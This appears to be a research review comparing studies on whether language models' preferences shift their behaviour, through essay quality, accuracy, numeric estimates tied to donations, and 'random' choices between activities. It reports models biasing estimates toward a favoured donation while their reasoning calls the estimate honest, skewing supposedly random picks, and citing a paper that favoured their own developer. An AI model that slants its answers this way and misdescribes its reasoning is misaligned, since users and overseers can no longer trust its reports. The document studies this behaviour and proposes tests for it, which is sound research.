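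Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences had small and inconsistent effects on accuracy. Five models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages and were told in the prompt that correct answers would let the user donate prize money to a named entity. In two models, accuracy rose with the model's preference for the entity, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. In another, accuracy fell as preference rose, and the other two showed no significant relationship.

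The correlation of 0.64 measures how consistently accuracy rose with preference, not the size of the increase. For that model, accuracy went from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. Averaging over 9,427 questions made this small difference detectable.

They found no effect when the models worked as agents on research questions and security challenges, but these tests were too small to detect an effect of that size. The research questions gave about 1,300 runs each for preferred and disliked entities. With a success rate near 50%, the gap between the two groups would have to be almost 4 percentage points to stand out from chance.

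### Preferences that change an answer

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects in *Value Leakage*. They asked models for estimates that are hard to check, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that they had a bet with a friend and would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Other prompts reversed the rule. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model's estimates should fall on each side about half the time.

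Betley and colleagues measured the bias like this:

bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

GPT-5.6 had the lowest bias of the leading models, at 0.16, meaning 58% of its estimates led to the good donation. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, with 90% of estimates leading to the good donation. Claude models often revised their assumptions until the total crossed the threshold, while their reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest. Qwen3.6's reasoning was more explicit about aiming for the good donation.

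This shows that the possible consequences affected the answers, but it is not quite a test of prediction. Betley and colleagues inferred each model's concern for good causes from the bias that this concern was supposed to explain, instead of measuring it first. It is also unclear whose interests the bias served. The bias was about as large when the only consequence was that the user and the friend might have to run 200 metres naked, so some of it may come from a preference for sparing the user.

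Another of their experiments did measure the preferences first, by having models rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In a new conversation, a group of friends who could not agree on their plans asked the model to pick one of two activities at random. GPT-5.5 chose activities more often the higher it had rated them, with a correlation of 0.82 across the 100 activities.

Betley and colleagues then gave the model a source of randomness. With a tool that returned the exact time, the correlation fell to 0.53. The model often checked the time before deciding which digits would favour which activity. With a coin-flipping tool, where heads naturally goes with the first option, the correlation fell to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

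The models' preference ratings might partly reflect their assessments of user welfare. Betley and colleagues collected separate ratings of user welfare, and the preference ratings usually explained the choices better. But the two sets of ratings were highly correlated, so the researchers could not rule this explanation out.

They also report an exploratory experiment on persistence, in which models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Of their experiments, this one is the most similar to the competition experiment, but its result suggests the opposite conclusion.

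### Models, stakes or tasks

Differences between the models probably explain some of the conflict. Betley and colleagues focused on Claude, GPT and Gemini models, while Zhou and Ackerman mostly tested open or smaller models and left out the most capable ones because of cost. But Kimi K2.5, which appears in both studies, was biased in the giraffe-style estimates and still wrote no better for the outcomes it preferred.

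Larger stakes did not always produce larger effects. A sponsor's offer to save 1,000 people had no detectable effect on an essay, while an unspecified good cause shifted an estimate of the number of giraffe spots by millions. All of these consequences are hypothetical, and a model may not treat any of them as real.

A explanation that fits better is that the tasks differ in how directly the model can act on its preferences. In the estimation task, the model can see exactly which answers lead to the good donation, and it doesn't have to pass up a correct answer to choose one, because none is available. In the essay competition, it would have to write better in general and beat unknown competitors. The activity experiment supports this explanation, because the correlation fell at each step as the tools gave the model less choice, while the model and its preferences stayed the same. The explanation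 also fits a money transfer, since completing it directly benefits the recipient.

On this account, a preference acts mainly as a tie-breaker, so it should predict a model's behaviour well when several responses seem equally acceptable and the model can identify which one serves the preference. Such cases are common in ordinary use. In another of Betley and colleagues' experiments, a user with a job offer asked for research on how much interesting work matters. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's responses cited a paper on how employees can reshape a dull job, compared with 15% when the user already worked at Anthropic.

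However, this account comes from comparing studies that differ in many other ways. A direct test would keep the model, outcomes and subject the same and change only how much freedom the task allows. For example, the model could write two essays and choose which to submit, with a different outcome attached to each. It could then write one essay for each outcome, as in the original competition.

### What a failed prediction can mean

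Suppose a researcher infers from pairwise choices that a model cares more about elephants than about cockroaches, and then finds that it writes equally good essays for both. The choices may have been a bad measure, perhaps because they reflected the wording of the options. The preference may be real but confined to questions about which animals to save. Or the model may still have the preference when it writes, but too weakly to affect the quality of the essays.

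The most informative comparison is to measure the preference again inside the task. The researcher could add a question to the essay prompt, asking which animal the sponsor should help, and compare the answer with the original ranking. Some copies of the task should leave the question out, because answering it could itself change the essay. Two further checks help to separate the explanations:

| Check | Bad measure | Context-bound preference | Preference too weak |
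|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the preference in a different way, outside the task | The measures disagree | They agree | They agree |
| Ask about it inside the task | No reliable pattern | The preference disappears or changes | It stays the same |
| Let the model's response decide the outcome directly | The original ranking predicts little | Choices follow the preference found inside the task | Choices follow the original ranking |

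The second measure has to be of a different kind, since two questionnaires, or two sets of forced choices, can agree closely because they share the same fault. The researcher should also repeat the task unchanged, because even a perfect measure cannot predict behaviour that does not reproduce, like the sycophancy in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*.

Slama and colleagues come closest to making this comparison in full, because they used the same entities and models throughout. The pairwise choices agreed with the direct rankings, so the measure of preference is probably reliable. Donation advice followed the same preferences in separate queries, so the preferences are not confined to one question. The gaps in accuracy were below one percentage point. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, and the most plausible explanation for the small gap is that their preferences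 were too weak to affect accuracy much. This does not explain why another model did slightly worse for the entities it preferred.

Slama and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effect might be so weak. Training for helpfulness may push a model to answer well whoever benefits, or the preferences may be shallow associations that affect how the model ranks the entities but give it no reason to act. Comparing versions of one model with different amounts of helpfulness training could help decide between these explanations. If the training suppresses the effect, versions with less training should show larger gaps in accuracy between liked and disliked entities, even when their preference rankings are the same.
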